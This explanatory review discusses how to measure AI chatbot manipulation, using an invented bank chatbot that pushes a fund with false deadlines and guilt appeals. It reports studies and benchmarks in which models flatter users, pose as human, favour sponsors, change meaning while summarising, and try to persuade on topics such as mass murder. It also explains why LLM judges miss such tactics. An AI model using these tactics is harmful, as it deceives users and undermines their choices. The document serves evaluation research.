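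The reanalysis also reports an average of 0.26 for the positive effects in Maier and colleagues' model. That figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the positive part of any bell curve has a positive average, and nobody who designs a nudge knows in advance whether its effect will be positive. Still, an overall average near zero doesn't show that no nudge works.

The bank chatbot's claim that "most people your age have joined" relies on social norms, and the evidence for this tactic is similarly uncertain. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of messages meant to improve people's health by telling them what others do or approve of. The messages had a small average benefit, which disappeared after correction for publication bias, so the chatbot's claim may not persuade anyone.

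An evaluator can't take an expected effect size from this literature, but can borrow its experimental designs. The most important addition is a group that never receives the tactic. Without one, if the same number of customers join the fund with and without disclosure, the evaluator can't tell whether the deadline still worked after disclosure or never worked at all. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), an overview of disclosure experiments, describes a vaccination study that had this problem. Disclosure made no difference to how three nudges performed, but the nudges had not increased people's intention to get vaccinated even without it.

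### What happens when researchers disclose a nudge

Most disclosure experiments compare a nudge with the same nudge plus a message about it. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges influenced behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones (g = 0.12, 95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.23; g is d adjusted for small samples). Disclosure had no detectable effect on outcomes such as people's intentions or their opinion of the nudge.

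These results count against Bovens's conjecture, but the small benefit of disclosure is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias put the estimate slightly below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. When Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group without any nudge, they found no detectable difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges. Several of the studies that found large benefits used disclosures that explicitly asked participants to help the researchers.

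Of the 117 effects Bruns and colleagues analysed, 103 involve defaults and only two come from outside the laboratory or the internet. Disclosure made almost no difference in those two (g = 0.02). The chatbot's deadline and its remarks about other customers and responsible parents aren't defaults. They are more like nudges that change the information people receive, for which Bruns and colleagues had only nine behavioural effects. Disclosure slightly weakened these effects on average (g = −0.06), but the interval from −0.19 to 0.06 is also compatible with no change.

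Disclosure has weakened nudges in a few experiments. In one that Michaelsen describes, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent when the researchers disclosed the default. In another, a message about others' choices between lotteries influenced people less once they knew its purpose.

Michaelsen agrees that disclosure rarely weakens nudges, but identifies six problems with the research, several of which could hide a nudge's reliance on concealment. One problem is that participants often don't understand the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about it. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed without a disclosure that the researchers had preselected an option, and only about 60 per cent noticed when a disclosure pointed it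 out.

A disclosure can itself persuade people. When Paunov and colleagues tested a disclosure message on its own in 2020, it changed behaviour at least as much as the default it was meant to reveal. Participants may also treat the message as an instruction. Many of these experiments nudge people to answer extra survey questions without pay, which benefits the researcher, and participants recruited online depend on researchers to approve their work. The stakes are usually low, so people may not care enough to resist.

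Another difficulty is that researchers disclose different things. They may reveal that a nudge exists, who is behind it, what it is for or how it works. Michaelsen suggests that a disclosure meant to counter manipulation should tell people at least that someone is trying to influence them and towards what. (Michaelsen's remaining criticism concerns surveys in which people say they prefer open nudges. These usually compare quite different policies, such as automatic enrolment and an information campaign, so people may be reacting to something other than openness.)

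The bank's evaluator could avoid some of these problems by having customers make a real choice from which the evaluator gains nothing. The evaluator should also check that customers understood the disclosure, but should not exclude those who didn't. Only people who saw the disclosure can fail a question about it, so excluding those who fail would make the disclosure group more attentive, on average, than the other groups.

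Even a disclosure that everyone understands may change nothing if people already want what the nudge encourages. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that susceptibility to nudges depends on these existing preferences, not on disclosure or on whether people decide automatically or deliberately. If a customer already meant to invest in a fund, a box that the bank ticked for her only saves her a click, and learning why the bank ticked it gives her no reason to change her mind.

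### Warnings during a conversation

A notice at the start of a conversation doesn't reveal each tactic as the chatbot uses it. Similarly, Hansen and Jespersen report that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, tend to object to subliminal advertising even if the advertiser announces it beforehand, because viewers still can't see it happening.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested warnings that appear during the conversation. They randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a "dark pattern", a tactic that exploits people's habits of thought to steer them, at five set points in each task. The chatbot flattered participants, favoured particular brands, claimed human experiences, raised topics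 that nobody had asked about and encouraged unwise behaviour. For example, it praised one hotel warmly and described another in a single plain sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. Participants made a decision after each tactic.

In two groups, a separate AI model checked each of the chatbot's replies, and an animated dog barked when the model detected a tactic. A message then appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a question for the participant to reflect on. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to type an answer before continuing. Designers call this requirement cognitive forcing, meaning that people must pause or respond before they accept a machine's suggestion. Two other groups read a briefing about the tactics before they began, and one of these also had to write an example of a message that used them. The control group had no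 help.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues mainly measured how many of the manipulative messages participants flagged by clicking an icon. They also recorded how often participants followed the chatbot's steering, and afterwards asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how present manipulative tactics had been.

| Group | Followed the steer | Flagged the message |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| **Briefing** | 60.0% | 10.0% |
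| **Briefing and writing exercise** | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| **Warning, could dismiss it** | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| **Warning, had to reply** | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss significantly reduced compliance compared with no help. Among participants who received this warning, 13 per cent chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the control group. They did not flag significantly more messages than the control group or report more manipulation afterwards. Across the whole experiment, 80 per cent of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages.

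Compliance in the group that had to reply was 8.7 points lower than in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that forced reflection fails, because the reported averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly 1 point higher to 18 points lower. The difference between the two warnings is about as uncertain, so having to reply may have undone much of the warning's benefit or made no difference. Both warnings included a question that invited reflection, so the experiment tested the effect of requiring a written answer, not the effect of reflection itself.

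Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest an explanation based on dual-process theory. A warning that people can dismiss may work as a quick cue, while composing a reply may use up the attention people need to examine the chatbot's message. This is a hypothesis, because the study did not measure attention, mental effort or deliberation. If it is right, a fall in compliance after a warning would not show that people had started to weigh the arguments, since they may have obeyed the warning instead of the chatbot.

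The warning may also have made people wary of everything the chatbot suggested. The reported compliance rates don't show whether it did, because the chatbot used the tactics on every group and the rates cover only decisions that followed a tactic. The dog also barked about four times per participant at messages where the script called for no tactic. In most decisions, participants chose whether to accept a suggestion, and a suggestion that comes with a compliment may still be good. The hotel choice is better evidence because one hotel was both cheaper and better rated, though participants didn't have to pay for or stay in the hotel they chose.

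People may not be able to resist a chatbot's influence even when they know it is selling something. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2026 shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that the chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its influence. In a 2024 experiment by Werner and colleagues, people who correctly recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product, though some may have done so because they liked it. A label that discloses a commercial interest also doesn't show people which tactics the chatbot is using.

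Forced reflection has a mixed record outside conversations too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which it reduced people's overreliance on AI advice more reliably than explanations did. In a 2026 study with 373 participants, however, three versions of forced reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The failure was especially clear among people with a low need for cognition, who may be the people an evaluator most wants to prompt to think.

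### Interpreting the result

Suppose the bank's evaluator tests three chatbots. One describes the fund without recommending it. The other two, the plain and pressing chatbots from the earlier invented test, both recommend it. Half of each chatbot's customers first read a notice: "The bank has told this chatbot to recommend one fund. It may mention deadlines, other customers or your family to encourage you to join." The notice is false for the chatbot that recommends nothing, so the evaluator must correct it afterwards. Customers then rate the fund, giving these invented averages.

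| | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| **No recommendation** | 45 | 45 |
| **Plain chatbot** | 55 | 52 |
| **Pressing chatbot** | 55 | 46 |

Without the notice, the two chatbots that recommend the fund each raise its rating by 10 points over the chatbot that doesn't. With the notice, the plain chatbot raises it by 7 points and the pressing one by 1. The notice therefore reduces the pressing chatbot's effect by 9 points and the plain one's by 3, which suggests that the pressing chatbot's influence depends more on customers not recognising what it is doing. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the evaluator would need a total of about 1,400 customers across the plain and pressing groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that 6-point difference.

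The comparison with the plain chatbot is necessary because a notice can also reduce the influence of honest recommendations. A customer who learns that the bank has told the chatbot what to recommend has good reason to trust its opinion less. Others may resent the notice and judge the fund more harshly. A fall in influence is therefore evidence that a chatbot relies on concealment only if it is larger than the fall for the plain chatbot with the same notice.

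The wording of the notice also affects how to interpret a fall in sign-ups. If the notice revealed that the offer would stay open, customers might stop hurrying because they knew the truth, not because they had recognised the pressure. The evaluator could give one group a notice that mentions deadlines and another a notice that also says there is no deadline. If only the second notice reduces sign-ups, customers were probably signing up because they falsely believed there was a deadline, and a general warning would not protect them from that belief.

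If the pressing chatbot had kept its full 10-point effect after the notice, that would not show that customers had deliberated. They might have skipped the notice, taken it as a hint about what the bank wanted them to do, or given in to guilt even though they knew how the chatbot had produced it. Misleading figures could also keep their effect after the notice. A customer who has seen only the fund's three good years will still overestimate the fund after learning that the chatbot wants her to invest. Writing down her reasons may also make her more confident in that overestimate.

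An evaluator can narrow down these possibilities by combining disclosure with strong and weak arguments. If the chatbot still influences customers after the notice, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones, particularly when they can concentrate, that is good evidence of deliberation, provided that the facts are accurate and reasonably complete. If the influence persists but attentive customers respond equally to strong and weak arguments, it more likely comes from open pressure, a cue they still trust or a preference they already had.

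## Coding an AI's messages for manipulative tactics

Experiments on argument quality and disclosure can need thousands of participants, so few evaluators could repeat them for every new version of a chatbot. Reading the chatbot's messages is much cheaper. The evaluator lists manipulative tactics, collects a sample of messages, has people or a language model mark the tactics in each one, and reports how often they occur. Researchers call a language model that does the marking an LLM judge. The resulting rate estimates the chatbot's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative cues. It doesn't measure efficacy, or how much the chatbot changes people's beliefs or behaviour. (Akbulut and colleagues measured both.)

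### Choosing and defining the tactics

A list of tactics reflects its makers' concerns. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested for six "dark patterns": favouring the developer's own products, befriending users to keep them talking, flattering their existing opinions, posing as human, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning while rephrasing or summarising it. They derived the list mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. They acknowledge that it omits confirmshaming, which means making people ashamed to decline, as the bank's chatbot does when it mentions responsible parents. The list also has no category for false deadlines.

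Lists of tactics can also include behavior that isn't manipulation. One of the prompts for harmful content asks the model to write an essay as a doctor recommending starvation diets. A model that complies has done something dangerous, but it has not manipulated the user, who asked for the essay. An average across all six categories therefore does not exactly measure how often a model manipulates users.

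Each tactic on the evaluator's list needs a definition that two people working independently would apply in the same way. Some definitions depend on facts that the message doesn't contain. For example, a judge can't tell from "the offer closes tonight" alone whether the urgency is false, so the bank's evaluator should give the judge a sheet of facts about the fund, including its charges, its full record and any real deadlines.

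Definitions of manipulative tactics can also cover good behaviour. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores 15 manipulation strategies. One of these, obfuscation, includes avoiding a clear choice between two options for two turns in a row. A careful financial adviser might do that until she knows when the customer will need the money. Another, "strategic sandbagging", covers a model that prefers one conclusion but presents itself as neutral. When the researchers told the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its scores for both strategies rose. They suggest that the model was wording its answers more cautiously, not manipulating people more harmfully. If so, the definitions probably count some honest neutrality as manipulation.

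### Checking the labels

Before trusting a judge, the evaluator needs a validation set, a sample of messages that at least two people have labelled independently. The evaluator compares their labels, settles any disagreements, and then compares the judge's labels with the result. If guilt appeals are rare, a random sample may contain hardly any, so it helps to add more examples of them. But the judge's accuracy on that sample won't match its accuracy on ordinary messages.

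The percentage of messages on which two raters agree is misleading when a tactic is rare. In an invented example, a person and a judge each find guilt appeals in 10 of the bank chatbot's 100 replies, but only 4 of these are the same replies. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, so their agreement is 88 per cent. If they had each marked 10 replies at random, they would still have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent. Kappa is the proportion of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

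kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which is poor.

Kran and colleagues' validation shows the same problem. Three people labelled 1,680 examples, and the researchers compared their labels with those of three LLM judges. On flattery of users' opinions, the judge Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27. On harmful content its kappa was 0.90. The overall kappas of 0.70 to 0.75 for the three judges hide this difference. The researchers also found signs that Gemini was lenient towards models from its own family when it judged whether they favoured their developer's products. This is a good reason to use judges from several companies.

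Agreement between coders can be much lower. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) wanted to build an interface that names a chatbot's tactics as people read its messages. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.49. An LLM classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The team dropped the classifier and had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, so that the interface could display that tactic.

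An evaluator who doesn't control the chatbot can't do this, but could test a judge in a similar way by instructing another model to use a named tactic in half its replies and checking whether the judge finds it. This test may be too easy. Volunteers who tried an early version of Smith and colleagues' chatbot often recognised the manipulation without help, and the researchers had to make it subtler.

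Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison between chatbots. Suppose a judge marks 80 per cent of the replies that contain guilt appeals and 5 per cent of those that don't. If a chatbot uses guilt in 2 per cent of its replies, the measured rate will be 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.5 per cent, and three quarters of the marked replies will be false alarms. If another chatbot uses guilt in 10 per cent of its replies, the measured rate will be 12.5 per cent. The second chatbot uses guilt five times as often as the first, but its measured rate is only about twice as high.

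The evaluator can correct for this if the validation set gives good estimates of both error rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first chatbot, the correction gives (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true rate. The correction fails if the judge's error rates on a new chatbot differ from those on the validation set, so each new chatbot needs at least a small sample of human labels.

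The evaluator must also say what the rate is a percentage of. If a chatbot appeals to guilt in 5 per cent of its replies, independently each time, about 40 per cent of its ten-reply conversations will contain at least one such appeal (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A bank would probably prefer to publish the 5 per cent figure, though both are correct.

### What the main benchmarks score

Benchmarks, standard tests that researchers run on many models, apply this method to different kinds of text. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extends DarkBench to more categories and to Chinese. Both benchmarks score single replies to written prompts. Other benchmarks use conversations in which a second language model plays the user. These include CogManip, PersuSafety (introduced in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, 2025) and the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, *It's the Thought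 that Counts*, 2025).

| Benchmark | Text | Simulated user | What judges record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DarkBench** | Replies of 14 models to 660 prompts | No | Whether the reply contains the dark pattern |
| **DarkBench+** | Replies of nearly 40 models to 2,088 Chinese and English prompts | No | The same, with 10 categories |
| **PersuSafety** | Conversations in which a model has a persuasive goal | Yes | Unethical tactics, mainly deceptive and emotional |
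| **CogManip** | Four-turn conversations between 13 models and users in 1,000 scenarios | Yes | 15 strategies, each from 0 to 10 |
| **Attempt-to-Persuade** | Three-round conversations on 600 topics | Yes | Whether the model tries to persuade |

Kran and colleagues found dark patterns in 48 per cent of replies, with model averages ranging from 30 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61 per cent (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79 per cent, and flattery of users' opinions the least common, at 13 per cent. The researchers designed the prompts to elicit these patterns, so the rates don't represent everyday use. In one prompt, a lonely user who has had a terrible day asks the model to chat and says they could use a friend. A warm reply may count as an attempt to keep the user talking, even though the user asked for warmth.

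Liu and colleagues report lower averages of 28.2 per cent in Chinese and 28.9 per cent in English. The drop doesn't show that models have improved, because the categories, prompts, models and judges all changed. The researchers also excluded replies in which a model refused for safety reasons, which can raise a cautious model's rate. If a model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 5 of the other 10, its rate would be 50 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

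PersuSafety covers subjects closer to the bank's. According to Kowal and colleagues, its conversations concern relationships, marketing, digital privacy, careers, money and health. A conversation can reveal chatbot tactics that a single reply can't, such as becoming more insistent each time the customer hesitates.

In CogManip, the tested model receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Its total score ranges from 0 to 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, clearly higher than the other nine models. Two of the most confrontational strategies, flatly denying what users remember and defending an error after users have pointed it out, never appeared in 13,000 conversations.

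The absolute scores mean little, however, because Yue and colleagues told the judge that a single extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation and that it should not "give 0 lightly". People who scored 1,680 of the conversations agreed with the judge only loosely. Even after the researchers adjusted for some people scoring more harshly than others, the correlation was 0.459, so the two sets of scores shared only about 21 per cent of their variation. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence of consistency and cite a tiny p-value, but with so many conversations, that shows only that the correlation isn't zero.

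Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users resisted less when models manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario. This is weak evidence of how people would respond, because the researchers had instructed the simulated user to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the model targeted its weaknesses, and the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance.

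Kowal and colleagues ask their judge model only whether a message is an attempt to persuade. They avoid finer scores because, when they asked GPT-4o to rate how hard another model had been told to persuade, its accuracy fell from 86 per cent on the coarsest scale to 2 per cent on a 100-point scale, where it kept choosing numbers such as 85. On the yes-or-no question, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84 per cent of the time (kappa 0.66). The human raters' kappa with one another was 0.57.

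Every model tried to persuade on harmless topics. On clearly harmful ones, such as mass murder, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. In a separate comparison of five judges, its attempt rate on these topics ranged from 56 to 65 per cent. When a different model played the user, the rate ranged from 57 to 74 per cent, partly because GPT-4o refused less often. The simulated user can therefore affect the result even when judges score only the persuader's messages.

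*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade on the clearly harmful topics, but Gemini 3 Pro almost always did, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75 per cent when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which told it to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate also fell from about 90 per cent at the low reasoning setting to about 25 per cent at the high one. A published rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions and settings, so the bank would need to test its chatbot with the instructions and settings it uses.

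An attempt to persuade is not necessarily manipulative. The bank's plain and pressing chatbots both try to persuade customers to join the fund, so both would score close to 100 per cent on this evaluation. The evaluation's results are alarming for topics such as mass murder because nobody should argue for these, even honestly.

### Reading a route off a text

The benchmarks count tactics or attempts, but some researchers also infer from the tactics how a message persuades. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) studied which persuasive techniques five models use when nobody has asked them to persuade. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts into questions about mental health, marketing, politics and everyday science, and simulated 6,000 conversations with users who responded in 15 styles. They told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal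 instructions in others. An LLM judge looked for 40 techniques in the models' replies and in popular human comments on the same posts.

Under the minimal instructions, the judge found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9 per cent of the models' replies and 22.6 per cent of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony, and sometimes used threats and time pressure, which the models rarely or never used. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic became even more common, while encouragement to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7 per cent.

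Roughly four in ten of the techniques the judge listed in a validation sample of model replies matched neither expert's labels. The judge also performed worse by one measure on human comments, so it may have missed techniques there and exaggerated the difference between models and people. But such errors probably don't explain all of the threefold difference in appeals to logic, and models probably write in a more argumentative style than people on Reddit.

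Poungpeth and colleagues then connect this difference to the elaboration likelihood model. They say that human persuasion leans towards the peripheral route, while models persuade mainly through the central route. The data can't support this, because the route depends on the reader's thinking, and the researchers didn't measure any person's thinking or attitudes. Language models played the users.

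A logical style doesn't guarantee that readers follow the logic. A hurried customer who sees five numbered reasons for joining the fund may just be impressed that there are five. A model that uses more logic might still persuade many people by the peripheral route. Conversely, a frightening personal story on Reddit may lead someone to look up the risks and think about them for an hour. So the bank would be wrong to conclude that its chatbot must be persuading people rationally just because it mostly gives reasons.

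### One sentence, four readers

Suppose the bank's chatbot writes, "Most people your age have already switched," and four customers in their thirties read it. The claim is true, because 7,000 of the bank's 10,000 customers in their thirties have moved their savings into the fund.

- Ana has studied the charges and wants to know whether the fund suits people who won't retire for thirty years. She treats the choices of similar people as modest evidence that it does, and asks whether they chose the fund or the bank enrolled them automatically. For her the sentence is an argument.
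- Ben is waiting for a bus. He assumes that so many people can't be wrong, and joins without reading further. For him the sentence is a shortcut.
- Carla reads everything, including the fund's mixed record. Because she expects a popular fund to be good, she dismisses its two bad years as bad luck. The sentence has biased her thinking, much as *Consumer Reports* did for careful readers of an ambiguous description in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment.
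- Dev concludes that the charges are too high, but feels embarrassed to have fallen behind his friends and joins anyway. The sentence has put pressure on him.

A judge would probably label the sentence "social proof" in all four conversations. That label is correct, since the chatbot did mention what other people had done. But if the evaluator's scheme also classed social proof as peripheral, that classification would be wrong about Ana, who weighed the information, and misleading about Carla and Dev, who thought carefully about the fund.

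To learn which role the sentence usually plays, the evaluator would have to vary it and compare customers' responses. Using an invented fund as before, the evaluator could tell one group that 7 of 10 customers their age had switched and another that 7,000 of 10,000 had. Customers who treat the sentence as evidence should give more weight to the larger number, as students did in the study by Darke and colleagues when an exam policy would affect them. If both versions raise ratings equally, customers are more likely to be following a shortcut or yielding to pressure. The evaluator could then ask them whether they chose what they thought best. Dev would say no if he answered honestly.

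### The Persuasion Index

The same difficulty affects automatic tools that score the style of a text. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) describes one that uses 55 features of the wording to score a text on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, authority, politeness and urgency. The tool relies mainly on fixed word lists and rules, so a user can trace every score to particular words. Gong and colleagues group the dimensions under Aristotle's logos (reason), ethos (character) and pathos (emotion). They link logos to the central route and pathos mainly to peripheral routes.

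For many features, the score depends on how often matching words occur:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Here r is the number of matches per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and e is about 2.718. Two matches per 100 tokens give a score of 0.63, and eight give 0.98, so further matches soon add little to the score.

One feature of the logic dimension counts words such as "because" and "therefore". Suppose two 50-token messages from the bank each contain one such word. One recommends the fund "because the charge is 0.2 per cent a year" and the other "because it is the right thing to do". Both have two matches per 100 tokens, so both score 0.63 on this feature. The first message would also get credit under evidence for containing a number, even if the number were false.

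Gong and colleagues state that the scores do not show whether a claim is true or an argument valid, only that logical wording may make central processing easier. They also note that a large number of supporting reasons can work as a peripheral cue for people who care little about the topic. A high logos score is therefore not reliable evidence that readers have weighed the arguments.

The index could still help the bank's evaluator prepare an experiment. If the plain and pressing chatbots are supposed to differ only in their use of deadlines, social proof and guilt, their messages should score about the same on evidence, specificity and logical connectives. If the pressing chatbot scores much lower on these, it may be giving customers fewer facts as well as more pressure, and the evaluator should rewrite its messages before testing them.

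## Measuring what a conversation does to people

Classifying a chatbot's messages can't show whether Ben joined the fund because of what he read or would have joined anyway. To measure the chatbot's effect, an evaluator has some people talk to it, gives similar people a different experience, and compares the two groups. The second group's experience, called the control condition, largely determines what the comparison measures.

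The fullest example is the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

### How the Google DeepMind experiments worked

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. Under explicit steering, Gemini was told to persuade the participant of a particular position and to use manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, it was told to argue for a position but was not told to manipulate. In the control condition, participants read six "flip cards" that all favoured one side.

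The finance experiments most resembled the bank's chatbot. Participants thought they were testing an investment platform and divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. Gemini or the cards then promoted one fund, and participants divided the money again. In the policy experiments, people rated their support for proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the health experiments, they rated their preference between two invented supplements.

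The researchers counted two kinds of belief change instead of averaging these changes. If a participant began on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the position that Gemini or the cards promoted, crossing the midpoint counted as a "flipped belief". If the participant already leaned towards that position, moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale counted as a "strengthened belief". A customer whose rating of the bank's fund rose from 40 to 55 would therefore count as a flip, and so would one who went from 49 to 51. A customer who went from 5 to 45 would not, although her opinion changed far more.

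Participants could then act on their views. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance they could ask to speak to a professional adviser, or stake an extra payment of about $1 on the strategy they had chosen. In health they could ask to see an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. (The groups, funds and supplements were inventions, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

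These choices are more convincing than ratings because participants thought real money was at stake, but some are ambiguous. Someone who asks to see a financial adviser may want to check what the chatbot told her. The $1 stake could double, stay the same or halve, so it was a good bet unless a fall was at least twice as likely as a rise. About half of the people who had only read cards took it.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. In the finance experiments, however, Gemini might promote either fund, and neither was clearly the wrong choice. The study therefore measured whether Gemini could influence people, not whether it led them into harm. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real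 world. Google DeepMind has released the materials for other researchers and bases its own tests for harmful manipulation on the study's methods.

### More cues, but little more effect

The table gives the percentage of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

| Domain | Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Strengthened belief | 47 | 55 | 56 |
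| | Flipped belief | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| | Signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| | Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **Finance** | Strengthened belief | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| | Flipped belief | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| | Asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| | Staked bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| **Health** | Strengthened belief | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| | Flipped belief | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| | Asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| | Paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

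In policy and finance, Gemini changed more beliefs than the cards did. In health, it did so only under explicit steering, and only for belief flips. Its effects on behaviour were smaller, and were statistically significant only for petitions and the investment stake.

Telling Gemini to manipulate made a significant difference in only three of the twelve rows, which were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief outcomes in health. But before rounding, the rate was higher under explicit steering in every row. Each participant contributes to three rows, so the rows aren't independent, but the pattern suggests that the instruction had some effect. For flipped beliefs about policy, the counts imply a 95 per cent interval from about 3 points lower under explicit steering to about 10 points higher. The experiments were too small to rule out a modest increase from manipulation.

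The researchers used an LLM judge to check every reply Gemini gave in the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group of people ("othering"), casting doubt on the user's environment (such as the news media), casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. The researchers had validated the judge only on policy conversations, so they did not use it on the finance or health ones.

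The judge was much less accurate on harder replies. On clear examples that experts on manipulation had labelled, it was right 94.8 per cent of the time. Of the cues it reported, 92.8 per cent were real (its precision), and it found 93.8 per cent of the real ones (its recall). On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time, and its precision fell to 69.9 per cent.

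Experts also labelled a few of the difficult replies. Their agreement with the judge was poor (0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), and their agreement with lay raters was slightly worse than chance (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues find it encouraging that the experts agreed more with the judge than with the lay raters, but 0.15 is too low to justify much confidence in the judge on difficult cases. Neither set of examples resembles Gemini's ordinary replies, so an evaluator can't use these figures to correct the published rates. However, the judge probably made similar mistakes in both conditions, and those mistakes alone would not produce a gap as large as the one between 8.8 and 30.3 per cent.

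The judge found manipulative cues more often when another language model played the participant than when a real person did. With simulated participants, it found cues in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. They were also free to have the model behave more aggressively when no person would read its replies. Benchmarks that use simulated users may therefore overstate how often a model would use manipulative cues on real people.

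In the policy experiments, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues but did not significantly change any of the four outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy, so evaluators should measure both. They would want both measures even if it did, because they regard even failed attempts as harmful. The two kinds of steering also represent different dangers. Someone may deliberately tell a model to manipulate people, or may give it an innocent-looking goal, like the bank's instruction to recommend its fund, which the model may then pursue by manipulative means.

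In an exploratory analysis of individual cues, participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when Gemini maligned a group or cast doubt on the user's environment. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

These correlations don't show what effect the cues had, because Gemini's use of them depended partly on the participant. It may have used fear more often on people who were already resisting, in which case fear would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little. The topic could also affect the correlations, since people are probably easier to frighten about facial recognition than about funding for public broadcasting, and they may hold firmer views on one than the other. An evaluator could learn more by randomising each cue.

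The evidence for a gap between propensity and efficacy comes entirely from the policy experiments. In health, explicit steering raised the rate of flipped beliefs from 41 to 55 per cent, but nobody knows how many cues Gemini used there. If it used many more under explicit steering, cues and effects may have risen together. The judge's errors would also tend to make any real link between cues and outcomes harder to detect. So the bank couldn't cite this study as evidence that false deadlines and guilt appeals are harmless. The study does show, however, that a chatbot can change many people's minds while using few of the eight cues.

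### What the flip cards can and cannot show

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which depend heavily on the cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 316 people under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 of those who read the cards:

odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = 4.76

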